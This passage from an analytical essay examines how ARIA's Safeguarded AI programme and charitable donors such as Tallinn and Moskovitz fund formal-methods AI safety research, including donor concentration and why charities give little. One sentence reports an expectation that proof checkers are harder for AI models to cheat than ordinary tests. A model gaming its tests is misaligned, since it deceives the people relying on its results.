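A funder could settle part of the question of whether ARIA displaces or attracts donations by publishing its reasons for reducing or increasing a grant. Otherwise, the best test would compare teams that ARIA narrowly accepted with teams it narrowly rejected. Suppose ten accepted teams had each received £100,000 a year in donations and this fell to £60,000, while ten similar rejected teams stayed at £100,000. ARIA would then have displaced about £40,000 a year per team. If donations to the accepted teams rose to £140,000 instead, ARIA would have attracted about £40,000 a year per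 team. The test would require ARIA to release its rankings and universities to publish donations by research team. Even with that data, one donation the size of Atlas's would distort a sample of 20 teams.

### Does the larger payer set the direction?

ARIA can change direction quickly, as it did with the £18m award, and Dalrymple praised the agency for letting directors change course "before the picture is complete". Charitable money, by contrast, seems to come from many people with different opinions.

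Charitable funding depends mostly on two donors. Tallinn provided three-quarters of the money in the ledger, and he and Moskovitz, who gave directly or through Coefficient Giving, together provided 95%. If either lost interest, the effect on charitable funding would be as abrupt as anything ARIA has done.

Philanthropic funders give recipients more freedom. Most of their grants to Topos were not tied to a specific purpose, so its mathematicians could choose their own problems. ARIA pays for agreed work in stages and can end a contract with 60 days' notice. If ARIA ended its funding of Topos, the institute would lose almost a third of its income. Topos had about $1.0m in cash and investments in September 2025, enough for five months of costs. It would also still have its donors and its US grants. A company that depends mainly on ARIA would be more exposed.

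So far ARIA has used its freedom mostly on competitions it hadn't yet decided. It let the existing application projects finish, and according to Ammann's programme page, the change of director did not affect the tooling teams' contracts. Bidders for the second-phase awards lost out, some after spending months on their proposals.

ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI in response to the progress of commercial AI models. The companies that build those models therefore did more to change the programme's direction than any charity did, but none of the ratios include them.

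ARIA hopes to influence AI companies in return. It plans to release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple expects the companies to use them in training because a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than ordinary tests. If he is right, ARIA will affect how companies train their models while spending a tiny fraction of what they do. He calls this a win for both sides, but a donor who worries that AI is already advancing too fast might be less willing to help make models better at reasoning.

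### Why do charities give so little?

ARIA's directors are supposed to look for neglected fields, so people who support its approach can read its large share as a sign that it found one. The history of CatColab fits this reading, as a donor started the project and ARIA paid to expand it.

Sceptics can read the same figures as a sign that informed funders have judged formal methods unpromising. Charitable funders of AI safety spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, employ people who know the subject well, and have given formal methods very little. Perhaps they share Dickson's doubts about world models, or Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about verified software as a substitute for work on AI itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main panel recommended no funding for Topos in 2024. ARIA has also dropped its plans for further work on physical systems, although it gave other reasons.

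That is real evidence, but it is limited. Only two years later, the same fund made its large grant to Atlas, which is hard to explain if the fund's assessors thought formal methods were hopeless, though Atlas's newer plan to help launch organisations may have been part of the appeal. Dickson's objection is also much weaker against verified software.

Charities might also give little because few people ask them. Not many researchers work on formal methods for AI safety, and a team with £3m from ARIA has little reason to spend weeks applying for $200,000. Donors may also think that companies will pay for theorem provers anyway, which is roughly what Dalrymple concluded about the machine-learning strand. In both cases, a small charitable total would not show whether donors believe in the approach.

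Knowing how many applications charities reject would help to separate these explanations. If Coefficient Giving had funded one of 40 good proposals on verification, the sceptics' reading would look strong, whereas funding one of two would suggest a shortage of researchers. Funders don't usually publish rejections, but they could publish a count by subject without identifying applicants.
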